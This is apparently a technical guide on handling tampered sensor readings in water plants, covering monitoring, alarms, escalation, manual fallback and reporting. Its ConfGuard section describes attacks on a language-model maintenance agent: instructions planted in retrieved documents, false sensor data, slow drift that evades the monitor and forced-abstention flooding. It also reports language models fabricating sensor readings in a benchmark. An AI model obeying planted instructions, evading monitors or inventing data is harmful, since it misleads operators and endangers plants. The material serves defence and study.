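*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) changes network addresses to make it harder for an intruder to map the plant. It first checks these changes in a simulation of the plant and can block them before they happen. It does not detect replays, but a badly timed address change can delay commands and disturb the process, much as a badly timed test signal can.

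A neural network forecasts how each proposed change would affect the process, and the software rejects any change that would take a reading outside its safe range. For SWaT's first tank, that range was 500 to 800 millimetres. A separate mass balance checks the network's forecasts in case someone has contaminated its training data.

In 50 randomised runs based on SWaT, BALLAST cut the success rate of an intruder's network scan by 85 percent and caused no safety violations, while the closest earlier method caused five. With 50 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is too high for a system that changes addresses every few minutes.

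An operator could check a watermark in the same way. If the example tank stands at 298 centimetres and its normal band ends at 300, the simulation would reject a test that adds 5 centimetres. But the simulation cannot safely rely on the suspect gauge alone, because a replayed reading of 200 centimetres would make the same test look safe.

### Where operators cannot accept a test signal

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that a watermark is a disturbance and inevitably affects control. The effect matters little in a half-full tank, but it can be unacceptable where the process has almost no margin, such as chemical dosing in drinking water, a vessel near its pressure limit or a generator about to reconnect to the grid. Aftabi and colleagues warn that watermarks in machine tools can lower product quality. Weerakkody and colleagues write that a watermark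 should never be large enough to push a system out of its operating region.

Equipment that can only switch on or off cannot follow small random changes in a command. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit such equipment. Switching a large pump at random could also cause wear and pressure surges. The software should suspend its tests during start-up or after a burst pipe, when operators need to know that every change they see comes from the process.

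Such a plant can still use changes it has to make anyway as tests. If operators clean a filter every day, they can vary the time at random and check whether the pressure and flow respond as they should. With only one test a day, a replay could run for hours before the next one. For faster detection without any disturbance, the plant can have sensors sign each reading together with a counter, or send a second measurement over a separate connection.

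## What the AI system does with a doubtful reading

When a check flags a reading, software still has to determine what to give the AI. Suppose the example tank's gauge sticks at 151 centimetres while the water rises by 2 centimetres a minute, and a cumulative sum test raises an alarm after four minutes. A model that recommends pump settings still needs a level every minute. The software can pass on the 151 with a warning, give it less weight, replace it with an estimate or repeat the last good value. It can also abstain, which means the AI does not act on the input and a person or a simpler system handles the case.

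Each response has a cost if the suspicion is right and another if it is mistaken.

| Response | If the reading is false | If the reading is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on with a quality flag | The model may ignore the flag and use the false value | Little harm, unless the model discards flagged values |
| Lower its weight | The false value still distorts the result | The result becomes slightly less accurate |
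| Replace it with an estimate | The estimate drifts, or contains the same error | Errors in the model replace a good measurement |
| Hold the last good value | The held value goes out of date, or was already false | The AI misses a real change, such as a burst pipe |
| Abstain | The plant loses the AI's help during an attack | A person does unnecessary work and the decision comes later |

### Quality flags

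The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* lists the reasons that OPC UA can attach to a quality flag, including a failed sensor, a lost connection that leaves only the last usable value, a simulated value and a value calculated from too few good sources. The OPC Foundation explains that the standard requires software to check the status code before using a value, take care with uncertain values and never use bad ones.

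A neural network that accepts only numbers can't follow an instruction to treat a doubtful reading with care. An engineer can add a second input that flags the reading as doubtful, but the network will learn to use the flag only if the training data contain enough flagged readings.

Default settings can also remove the warning. According to Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation of an industrial data platform, the platform treats a value without a code as good. By default, it leaves bad values out of its responses and treats uncertain ones as bad. The false 151 therefore arrives as a good reading if a converter has dropped the flag, while the model may receive an unexplained gap if the flag survives.

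A language model may fill such a gap with an invented number. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examined failures in a benchmark that tested seven language models on 141 maintenance scenarios based on a data centre's cooling equipment. The failures included fabricated sensor readings and miscounted events. The paper recommends leaving such data operations to ordinary query software. In the tank example, that software could report "no valid level since 12:04" instead of an empty field.

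A value can also be flagged as good even though no sensor measured it. OPC UA has a code for a value that someone has forced by hand, usually after disconnecting the input, and it classes that code as "good". If a technician forces the level to 150 during a calibration and forgets to undo it, software that reads only the main category will accept 150 indefinitely.

### Estimates from other sensors

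Giving a doubtful reading less weight works for small or brief errors. Suppose the software predicts the tank's level from its previous estimate and the two flow meters, then adds 90 percent of this prediction to 10 percent of the gauge's reading. If the gauge is accurate and the inlet meter reads 2 percent too high, the estimate will be off by less than 2 centimetres. But if the gauge is stuck at 151 centimetres, the estimate will level off at 169 while the water keeps rising.

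Replacing the reading entirely avoids this. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, describes systems that switch from sensor readings to estimated states when a detector raises an alarm. In one method, the software regularly saves a correct state in secure storage and, after an alarm, calculates the current state from the saved one. For the tank, it would add the net inflow since the save to the saved level. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) extends this method to more complex systems.

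The saved state has to be older than the tampering. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) points out that a detector needs time to notice a slow attack, so the stored history may already contain false values. It therefore makes the history window long enough for the detector to catch such attacks within it. The stuck gauge already reads 8 centimetres too low when the alarm sounds, and an estimate that starts from its latest reading would keep this error. The cumulative sum test took 26 minutes to detect the slow drift, so in that case the saved level would have to be at least 26 minutes old. If a drift is too slow to detect, no saved gauge reading is safe, and someone has to measure the level another way.

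An estimate also gets worse with time. The inlet meter's 2 percent error puts the estimate off by another 12 centimetres every hour, so an engineer who can tolerate an error of 20 centimetres should let the estimate expire after 100 minutes.

The estimate must not depend on the suspect sensor. An autoregressive model of the gauge, for example, would continue a false trend. The dependence can be harder to see in a neural network that takes all the plant's sensors as input, so engineers should test whether the estimate changes when they alter the suspect reading. In September 2005, staff at Taum Sauk saw that the reservoir's level differed from the sensor readings and added 0.4 feet to the readings in the controller's program. The corrected values still came from the sensors in the loose conduit, so any further movement of the conduit would make the values wrong again.

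Operators need to see that a value is an estimate, which meters it came from and how old its starting point is. Without that label, an operator might see that the estimated level agrees with the flow meters and conclude that the gauge works, when they agree only because the software calculated the level from those meters. OPC UA can mark stored values as raw, calculated or interpolated, so the historian can preserve the distinction if engineers use these markings.

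### A held value that disturbed Europe's power grid

When nobody has chosen a response, the system often holds the last value. On 9 January 2019, a communication line between an Austrian and a German substation failed. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that the equipment sent a measurement only when the value changed, so the failure looked like a constant flow.

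The controller of TenneT, a German grid operator, kept using the last value, which showed an export of 723 megawatts to Austria over four lines. Wind power then fell, and the actual flow reversed to an import of up to 330 megawatts. The controller calculated a surplus that did not exist and reduced the power supply, which left the area short by up to 1,000 megawatts.

The frequency of the continental European grid was low by an average of 0.03 hertz for 44 hours. On the evening of 10 January, the error coincided with a routine dip caused by changing power schedules, and the frequency fell to 49.808 hertz. This was the largest deviation since 2006, and France automatically disconnected about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial demand.

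TenneT's controller had a second input for each line, but equipment in the control centre produced both inputs from the same measurement, so they matched when staff compared them. Staff later compared the flows with neighbouring operators by phone. These matched too, because TenneT took its figures from other measuring points, not the controller's inputs. The next morning, staff compared the controller's inputs with the separately measured flows and found the error.

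ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes the measures that grid operators adopted after the 2019 incident. Duplicate measurements must come from different sources over different communication paths. An alarm warns of a possibly frozen value if a measurement hardly changes for, say, a minute. Software can also compare measurements with the state estimate, mark suspicious ones and exclude them from the controller. A broken line caused the 2019 incident, but deliberately freezing the value would have affected the controller in the same way.

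### Keeping rejected readings out of memory

An AI system may store readings as recent context, as a reference for later checks or as material for retraining. If rejected readings enter any of these stores, the next false reading will look more normal. The software should keep rejected readings in a separate archive that investigators can examine but the model cannot use.

But some rejected readings are accurate, such as those from the first days after the tank gets a larger inlet pump. Without them, the model would never learn the new filling rate. Someone therefore has to review the archive and release accurate readings for training once the cause is clear.

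### ConfGuard, a monitor for a maintenance agent

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) combines abstention with a protected history. Its monitor supervises a language-model agent that schedules maintenance. A neural network estimates a machine's remaining life from 30 operating cycles of sensor readings. The agent uses the estimate, looks up the relevant procedure and issues a work order. An attacker can falsify the readings or plant instructions in the documents the agent retrieves.

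Most of the tests used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines.

#### Remaining life as a clock

A machine with 100 cycles left should have 90 left after ten more cycles. Without a repair, its remaining life cannot rise, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle. The monitor uses this rule to calculate what the new estimate should be:

expected remaining life = median of (fᵢ − jᵢ)

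Here fᵢ is an earlier estimate and jᵢ is its age in cycles. The monitor uses the last 30 accepted estimates, and the median limits the influence of any single bad one. The network caps its estimates at 125 cycles, so the monitor also allows an estimate near the cap to stay there.

The monitor rejects an estimate that is too far above or below the expected value. The tolerance below the expected value was about 20 cycles. If the expected value is 100 and false sensor data push the estimate down to 35, the monitor rejects it. The case then goes to a human planner without reaching the agent, and the rejected estimate is not added to the history.

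#### Calibration on whole machine histories

Keeping rejected estimates out of the history makes the tolerance harder to set. After one mistaken rejection, the monitor compares later estimates with an older history and may reject those too. Consecutive windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on individual windows to give 5 percent false rejections, a version that stored only five estimates gave 14 percent.

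They therefore ran the monitor from start to finish on each of m clean machine histories and recorded the share of windows it rejected, L. They then chose the smallest tolerance that satisfied:

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 allows for the monitor rejecting everything on the next machine. Like conformal thresholds for alarms, this method guarantees an average false-rejection rate if new machines resemble those in the calibration set. But it counts each whole history as one example, so a 5 percent target needs at least 19 histories and a 1 percent target needs 99. Individual machines can have higher rates than the average. On the main dataset, the monitor rejected at least 7.6 percent of windows for the worst tenth of engines.

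#### Results on 10,196 windows

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often an attacker who knows the monitor's limits could cause a harmful decision with one undetected change. They call this covert reach. A decision is harmful if the agent orders immediate maintenance on a healthy machine or no maintenance on a failing one (suppression).

The baseline monitor, which uses a fixed physical range, cannot detect suppression, because a failing engine's estimate is still within that range after an attacker raises it from 24 to 89 cycles.

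| Dataset | Covert reach, healthy machines: fixed range → clock | Covert reach, failing machines: fixed range → clock | Clean windows that the clock escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines, one operating condition (10,196 windows) | 0.529 → 0.046 | 0.151 → 0 | 0.027 |
| Simulated engines, six operating conditions | 0.221 → 0.038 | 0.808 → 0.099 | 0.030 |
| Air-production unit, Porto metro | 0.998 → 0.104 | 0.500 → 0.183 | 0.075 |

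A learned detector that measured how unusual the sensor readings were did slightly better than the clock against a fixed attack on the main dataset. But when the attacker adapted to each defence, the attack succeeded on 50.4% of healthy windows with the detector and 4.6% with the clock.

The Porto metro recording is the only real data in the tests, and its results are weaker. It contains two failure episodes, far fewer than the 19 histories that the guarantee requires, and false rejections exceeded the 5 percent target. The tolerance was 2.5 days, longer than the two-day threshold for immediate maintenance. The low figures for simulated engines may therefore not apply to a waterworks with a few ageing pumps.

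#### A second check on the decision

An agent can receive accurate readings and still make a bad decision. *OperAItor* (2026), which studies language-model agents in chemical plants, notes that an agent may identify a fault correctly and then recommend an action that speeds up an automatic shutdown. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system in which statistical software detects faults and language models draft recovery plans, which the system then simulates and validates.

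ConfGuard's second check compares the agent's decision with one that a fixed rule derives from the estimate and its error range. In one example, a machine has an estimated 70 cycles left, with a range from 42 to 98, and the rule calls for an inspection. A false service bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance instead. The work order still gives the correct 70 cycles, so a check on the number alone would pass it. The second check rejects it because the decision doesn't match the rule's. The agent gets one more try before the case goes to a person.

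As published, the rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the upper end of the range is below 25 cycles. On the main dataset, the range extends 28 cycles above the estimate, so the estimated remaining life would have to be negative. Another calculation in the paper uses the lower end of the range instead, and the software probably does too.

None of 300 planted instructions changed the urgency of a decision. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that this follows from the design, because the check rejects every decision that differs from the rule.

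Without the first check, the second check makes false sensor data more dangerous, because the rule derives the wrong decision from the false estimate and forces the agent to adopt it. In the tests, sensor attacks succeeded on 54% of queries with only a defensive prompt, 88% with the second check added, and 12% with both checks.

The agent also needed the second try in normal operation. The main language model, Qwen3-14B, initially broke the simple urgency rule on 41 percent of clean queries, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule required something else. The second try reduced the share of clean decisions that people had to handle from 46 percent to 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is higher than the 2.7 percent for all windows because these queries came from machines that had already begun to wear out.

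#### Attacks that ConfGuard misses

A patient attacker can gradually shift the value the monitor expects, because the monitor adds any false estimate within its tolerance to the history. An attacker who did this continuously caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows, and could need as few as four windows to lower a new machine's estimate enough to cause one. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the false alarm rate to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5% because the reference had become too old. A reference the attacker cannot influence, such as a technician's manual measurement, would work better.

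The second check covers only the urgency of the work, so planted text could still change the part number, the technician's qualification or the time slot. These attacks succeeded on 16 percent of queries with ConfGuard, against 18 percent without it. A separate monitor that tracks where each value came from stopped them, but together the monitors sent 24 percent of the attacked queries to people.

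An attacker can also use false sensor data to make the monitor reject queries. One such forced-abstention attack made it reject 96.1% of them, so the agent did almost no work. At an assumed cost of $45 for each case a person handles, this comes to about $43 per decision. The attack causes no wrong maintenance orders and is easy to notice, since a sudden rise in rejections across many machines is unlikely in normal operation. But ConfGuard has no defence against it. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how many cases each machine can send to people, but they have not tested this. The system would also need a rule for handling cases above the limit.

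### Running a plant on predicted values

A maintenance decision can often wait for a person, but a pump may need a command within minutes. If the example tank is at 300 centimetres and the outlet pump stops, the tank can overflow in ten minutes. *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuing automatic control using predicted values.

Their system uses a digital twin, a model of the plant that runs alongside it. A classifier examines the residuals between the twin's predictions and the readings. When it is more than 80 percent confident of an attack, the controller switches from the readings to the predictions. It plans 15 steps ahead and keeps a safety margin from every limit:

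margin = 1.96 × standard deviation of the prediction + 0.5 × risk score

The risk score rises as the classifier becomes more confident of an attack. If the predicted tank level has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the first term is about 10 centimetres, so the controller has to keep the predicted level below 290 centimetres instead of 300. Adding the risk term lowers this limit further.

Homaei and colleagues tested the detector on recorded attacks from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds. Recordings cannot respond to new commands, so they tested the controller on a separate simulator with its own hydraulic equations. The table shows the results for SWaT.

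| Response to an attack | Cost relative to shutdown | Safety-limit violations | Time to return to a safe steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 1.000 | 0% | 64 minutes |
| Predicted values without margins | 0.563 | 8.3% | 7 minutes |
| Predicted values with margins | 0.437 | 2.1% | 4 minutes |

With margins, all the violations across 51 simulated attacks on the two plants were small and brief, whereas some were critical without them. Homaei and colleagues estimate that the true rate of critical violations with margins could still be as high as 6.9 percent, which is too much uncertainty for a plant where one overflow could injure people. The system also covers only false hydraulic readings, such as flow, level and pressure, and not falsified pump commands or chemical dosing.

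Detection took an average of 44 seconds, during which the controller still used the false readings. The detector wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of normal records. At one record per second, the plant would run on predictions for about 48 minutes a day while its sensors worked normally. Requiring 90 percent confidence would cut this to about 16 minutes but delay detection by another 12.5 seconds.

The controller resumes using the sensor readings after 60 consecutive normal records and another 30 seconds in which the readings differ from the twin's predictions by less than 5 percent. If the difference becomes too large, the controller hands over to a hardware failsafe, which may shut the plant down. Both tests rely on the suspect readings, so an attacker could send normal-looking values for 90 seconds to regain influence over the controller, or send extreme ones to force a shutdown. The published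 algorithm also does not remove false readings from the last ten plant states, which the twin uses as input. A separately wired level switch would give the failsafe a trigger that does not depend on the twin or the suspect gauge.

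## Alarms, escalation and fallback to manual operation

After software stops using a doubtful reading, a person has to find out what is wrong. Operators will do this promptly only if enough of the alarms they receive turn out to be worth investigating.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a waterworks has 50 detectors, each of which runs one check a minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Together they run 72,000 checks a day and raise 72 false alarms, or about 26,000 a year. If the plant has one real case of tampering a year and it sets off one alarm, about 1 in 26,000 alarms is real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take an operator 12 hours a day.

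Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the plant would get about 26 false alarms a year for every real one. Software therefore has to filter the alarms before they reach an operator.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after a check fails several times in a row. Requiring three failures in a row would produce about one false alarm every 38 years if false failures were independent. In practice, false alarms will be far more frequent, because one disturbance often makes a check fail for several minutes.

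For example, 36 of the 72 daily failures might be single-minute blips, while the other 36 come from six disturbances of six minutes each. The persistence rule removes the blips, but each disturbance still sets off an alarm in each of its last four minutes, for a total of 24. Merging consecutive alarms from the same detector leaves six. If three of these come from one pump start that triggered three neighbouring detectors, grouping by equipment leaves four.

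The software can then test whether an independent check on the same equipment has also failed, and mark the alert urgent if it has. If the second check fails 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, about 15 of the year's 1,460 alerts will pass this filter. About one urgent alert in 16 would be real, if the tampering sets off both checks.

Waiting three minutes, however, lets the level in the example tank rise by 6 centimetres at its usual rate, and by up to 30 if the outlet pump has stopped. Requiring checks to agree hides tampering that only one check can detect, so alerts without that agreement should go on a list that someone reviews every shift. Checks that share a sensor, such as the inlet meter, don't count as independent.

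The chance that an alert is real also depends on the current threat. In a week when attackers are breaking into similar plants, the operator might put the chance of tampering at 10 percent. With 15 false urgent alerts a year, or 0.3 a week, about one urgent alert in four would then be real. The plant could reasonably send a technician on weaker evidence than usual that week.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

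Two widely used documents, the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, give similar limits for alarm load. Both set the acceptable average for one operator at one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes. It classifies more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and recommends that floods occur in less than 1 percent of ten-minute periods.

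These limits cover every alarm the operator receives, including those for leaks and failed pumps. The 72 false tampering alarms would use up half of the acceptable load. A dip in the power supply could also set off all 50 detectors at once, flooding the operator with alarms just when the plant needed attention.

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response, so a slightly noisy gauge that can wait until next week belongs on a maintenance list. The standard also suggests giving only about 5 percent of alarms the highest priority. A doubtful level reading might warrant that priority if a pump depends on it, but not if it only feeds a monthly forecast.

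CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may miss critical safety information that the AI misses. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that every sensor is working.

### What a useful alert contains

An operator who sees "anomaly score 0.93" does not know where to go or how quickly. If the example tank's gauge sticks at 151 centimetres at noon, a more useful alert would contain the following.

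| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading | Tank level 151 cm, unchanged since 12:00 |
| Failed check | Mass balance: the flow meters imply 159 cm at 12:04 |
| Independent evidence | Both pumps running; gauge housing closed; no maintenance scheduled; high-level switch not tripped |
| AI functions affected | Pump recommendations suspended; leak detection still running on flow and pressure |
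| Time available | Overflow in about two hours at present flows, or 24 minutes if the outlet stops |
| Safe next step | Read the scale on the tank wall; do not reset the gauge |

The alert names the check that failed and describes the reading as doubtful, without calling it an attack, because a jammed float would produce the same evidence. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT, so a check that an operator can repeat with a calculator has an advantage.

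The agencies recommend that operators see the AI's monitoring data on their existing screens. They also want plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. An investigator can then tell whether the AI or an operator started a pump.

An intruder may be able to suppress the alert itself. In Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets*, Weiss cites an 18 August 2026 warning from CISA's Matthew Rogers that attackers were changing the programs on PLCs to turn off alarms in ways that operators did not immediately notice. At least one tampering check should therefore run on a separate device with its own connection to the control room. That device can send a short message every minute, so that an alarm is also raised if the messages stop.

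### An escalation path for the example tank

The following escalation path is an example. A real plant would choose its own times and owners, and at a small utility one person might be responsible for several steps.

| Step | Owner | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the reading | Monitoring software | Any check fails |
| Stop the AI from using the gauge | Monitoring software | The failure lasts three minutes, or a second independent check fails |
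| Read the level at the tank | Shift operator, or a technician the operator sends | The AI has stopped using the gauge |
| Involve security staff | Shift supervisor | The gauge is wrong and the technician finds no ordinary fault, someone has opened the housing without a work order, or another site has the same problem |
| Fall back to simpler control | Shift operator | Nobody has a trusted level by the time half the margin before overflow has gone, or the PLC itself is suspect |
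| Preserve evidence | Security staff, with the technician | Tampering is possible, and nobody has yet reset, replaced or reprogrammed a device |
| Return the gauge and AI to service | Plant engineer, with security staff's agreement | The gauge matches manual readings through a full cycle of filling and draining, and the PLC program matches a trusted copy |

The steps need not happen in this order. If the outlet pump stops and the tank could overflow in 24 minutes, the operator should switch to manual operation after 12, even if the technician is still driving to the site.

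Software takes the first two steps because they are quick and easy to reverse. If the alarm is false, the plant loses the AI's pump recommendations for perhaps an hour. Calling security staff or switching the plant to manual is more disruptive, so a person decides.

In many cases, a reading taken at the tank shows whether the gauge is wrong. If the technician arrives at 12:34 and the scale shows 151 centimetres, the gauge is right and the operator should look for a leak or a faulty flow meter. If the scale shows 219, the gauge is wrong. Debris around the float would explain the error. If the float is clean and moves freely, that would be a reason to call security staff.

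Falling back from AI to conventional automation does not help if both use the same faulty gauge. The PLC's ordinary program might stop the inlet pump at 300 centimetres, but if the gauge were stuck at 151, the program would keep filling the tank. The simpler control needs separate sensors, such as float switches that start and stop the pump at fixed levels. Otherwise someone has to operate the pump by hand and watch the scale.

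Repairs can destroy evidence. Restarting a PLC may erase its memory, and removing a gauge moves its float. Before doing either, the technician can photograph the installation, and security staff can copy the PLC's program and logs and export the original readings. If people are in danger or the tank is about to overflow, the repair comes first.

The return to service should not depend only on the suspect gauge behaving normally for a while, because an attacker could arrange that. If nobody finds the cause, the plant can replace the gauge and check the new one against manual readings every day for a few weeks.

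An attacker could also overload this path by making many good sensors look doubtful, as in the forced-abstention attacks on ConfGuard. The plan therefore needs a fixed order of priority. A technician who can visit only one site in the next hour should go to the tank closest to overflowing.

### Why safety shutdown needs its own sensors

A safety shutdown system stops the process when ordinary control has failed. At the example tank, this could be a high-level switch that cuts power to the inlet pump. If the shutdown used the same gauge as the controller, one false reading could cause an overflow and keep the shutdown from triggering.

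Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks at a dangerous moment once in ten years, and a separate shutdown switch fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years, compared with once in ten years if the shutdown relies on the same gauge. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, does not allow a sensor to be used for both control and shutdown if its failure would cause the hazard the shutdown should prevent, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

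The shutdown also needs separate wiring and logic. In an advisory on attacks that began by March 2026, the FBI and its partner agencies describe changes to PLC programs that disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned. At one site, the attackers kept the parts of the program that ran the equipment and added logic that overrode its safe operating limits. A switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would still have worked after such a change.

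Separate sensors do not guarantee protection, as the failure of the high-level switch at Buncefield showed. An AI system should not be able to bypass the shutdown. CISA and its partners point out that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

Stopping everything can be unsafe. A water utility that shuts down all its pumps will eventually lose pressure in its pipes, and untreated groundwater can seep in. The safe action for a single tank may be to stop the inflow, while for a whole town it may be to keep pumping under manual control.

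### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The guidance from CISA and its partners holds people responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Where AI only makes recommendations, a plant can handle them through its existing change-approval procedure. Regular involvement also keeps operators in practice for an emergency.

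The agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. They give no numbers. At the example tank, an engineer might suspend the AI's pump recommendations once the level estimate passes its 100-minute limit.

The AI should also be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. The agencies want plants to update their safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways it can fail, including instructions for bypassing or replacing it. The plans should cover both malicious activity against the AI and ordinary failures.

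The agencies "encourage" operators to follow the guidance but do not require it. A regulator or a contract can still make similar measures compulsory. The agencies also note that current international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT.

### Manual operation after the 2026 water attacks

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. A 30 July alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), says utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers reached PLCs directly over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor the connected equipment and in some cases could not run it. The effects included loss of pressure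 and flooding. At least one organisation found altered PLC programs at several sites.

These were intrusions into controllers, and the alert reports no falsified sensor signals. The attacks therefore provide little evidence of how well plants detect sensor tampering, but they show what happens when operators suddenly lose their automation. As of mid-August, the US government had not officially named the attackers, although officials and outside experts suspected Iran. The FBI and its partners had attributed the earlier campaign, which included false data on operators' screens, to a group affiliated with Iran.

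An operator in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Crews took the plant offline and asked residents to save water. Fortune (2026) reported that for a time the city could supply only the water in its tower. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump.

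Stored water gave them those hours. The example tank would give much less time. At 300 centimetres it holds 30 cubic metres, which lasts 37 minutes at an outflow of 48 cubic metres an hour. A plant's operators have to know how long the stored water will last before they decide how quickly a technician must be able to reach the site.

According to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), Braham was still running its plant by hand a week later, with a public works department of two people. They had disconnected the plant from the internet, so any change to the pumps or the treatment required someone inside the building. The mayor said that another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget. Keeping someone on site at all hours would take 168 hours of work a week, or more than four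 full-time jobs.

Other cities maintained service. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, kept its system running while its communications were down. Maple Plain used its contingency procedures, declared a local emergency to get help more easily, and had staff monitor the system around the clock (City of Maple Plain, 2026). Two days later, the mayor ended the emergency after consulting utility operators, emergency managers and the responding agencies.

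According to the FBI and EPA, how badly an attack affected a utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. Manual operation needs pumps and valves with hand controls, gauges that staff can read without the PLC, and people who know the right settings. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and test their backups and standby systems routinely.

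Restoring automation also carries risk, because a backup made after the intrusion may contain the attacker's changes. The FBI and EPA recommend checking backups before loading them, comparing the running program with a trusted copy, and inspecting connected modems, operator screens and workstations. Many PLCs have a key switch whose "run" position blocks changes to the program. Staff should check the program before switching to "run", or they may lock in the malicious version. In an alert, CISA (2026) adds that utilities need a clean backup in case an attacker changes the password and locks them out.

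The cause of an incident may not be obvious at first. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials told residents to boil their water. Weiss reports that the failure initially looked like an ordinary equipment fault. The water authority later disclosed that it was investigating unauthorised cyber activity that may have caused or contributed to it. Not every pump failure justifies a full security investigation, but a short check of the PLC's program and recent logins would take little effort.

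Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, says the attacks have caused limited disruption so far. She also reports that US officials warned of hackers using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks. If AI makes such intrusions easier, small utilities may have to operate manually more often than their staffing allows.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

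Each affected town in Minnesota initially saw only its own failed equipment. Braham learned that it was part of a larger attack after contacting the state's IT teams. Reporting incidents lets an agency connect them and warn other plants while the attack is still going on.

In the United States, most critical infrastructure operators do not yet have a general duty to report cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting a serious incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment. The final rule could still materially change who has to report and how (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

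Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, but this leaves out sector-specific rules. Under the reliability standard CIP-008, operators of the main US power grid have one hour to report a cyberattack after determining that it compromised or disrupted certain critical systems. The reports go to the industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

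Other operators can report voluntarily to CISA or the FBI. A useful report includes the time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected and a contact person. CISA's new form, released in November 2026, also covers whether the incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering or an insider. Records from the escalation path would supply most of this information.

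The European Union already has a general duty. Its NIS2 Directive covers energy, drinking water and wastewater, among other sectors, and sets three deadlines for a significant incident:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it
- a final report within a month of that notification

An incident can be significant if it could have caused severe disruption, even if it caused none. A falsified tank level might therefore qualify although staff prevented the overflow. The directive generally exempts small organisations. It works through national laws, which some countries passed late, so an operator has to check the rules in its own country.

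A second EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also covers physical sabotage, such as deliberately loosening a sensor's mounting. It requires a first report within 24 hours if an incident significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so. Countries had until July 2026 to designate the operators it covers. The reporting duty starts ten months after an operator receives notice, so for many it will begin only in 2027.

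## Recorded-attack datasets and how detectors are scored

Few plants have recordings of attacks on their own equipment, and operators rarely share the data they do have. Researchers therefore often test detectors on recordings from small test plants and simulations. A detector's published score depends on which recording they use and how they count its alarms, and changing only the counting rule can turn a poor score into an excellent one.

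### Four public datasets

*SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed detectors for industrial systems. Only a third of the papers used any public dataset, and the average paper used 1.3 datasets of any kind. The table describes four common public datasets that contain process readings.

| Dataset | Plant | Signals | Normal operation | Test period | Attacks |
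|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | Small working water treatment plant | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 41, of which most studies count 36 |
| WADI (2017) | Small working water distribution network | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 |
| BATADAL | Simulated town water network | 43 | 1 year | 3 months | 7 in the test period |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water equipment with simulated power generation | 86 | About 10 days | About 3 days | 50 |

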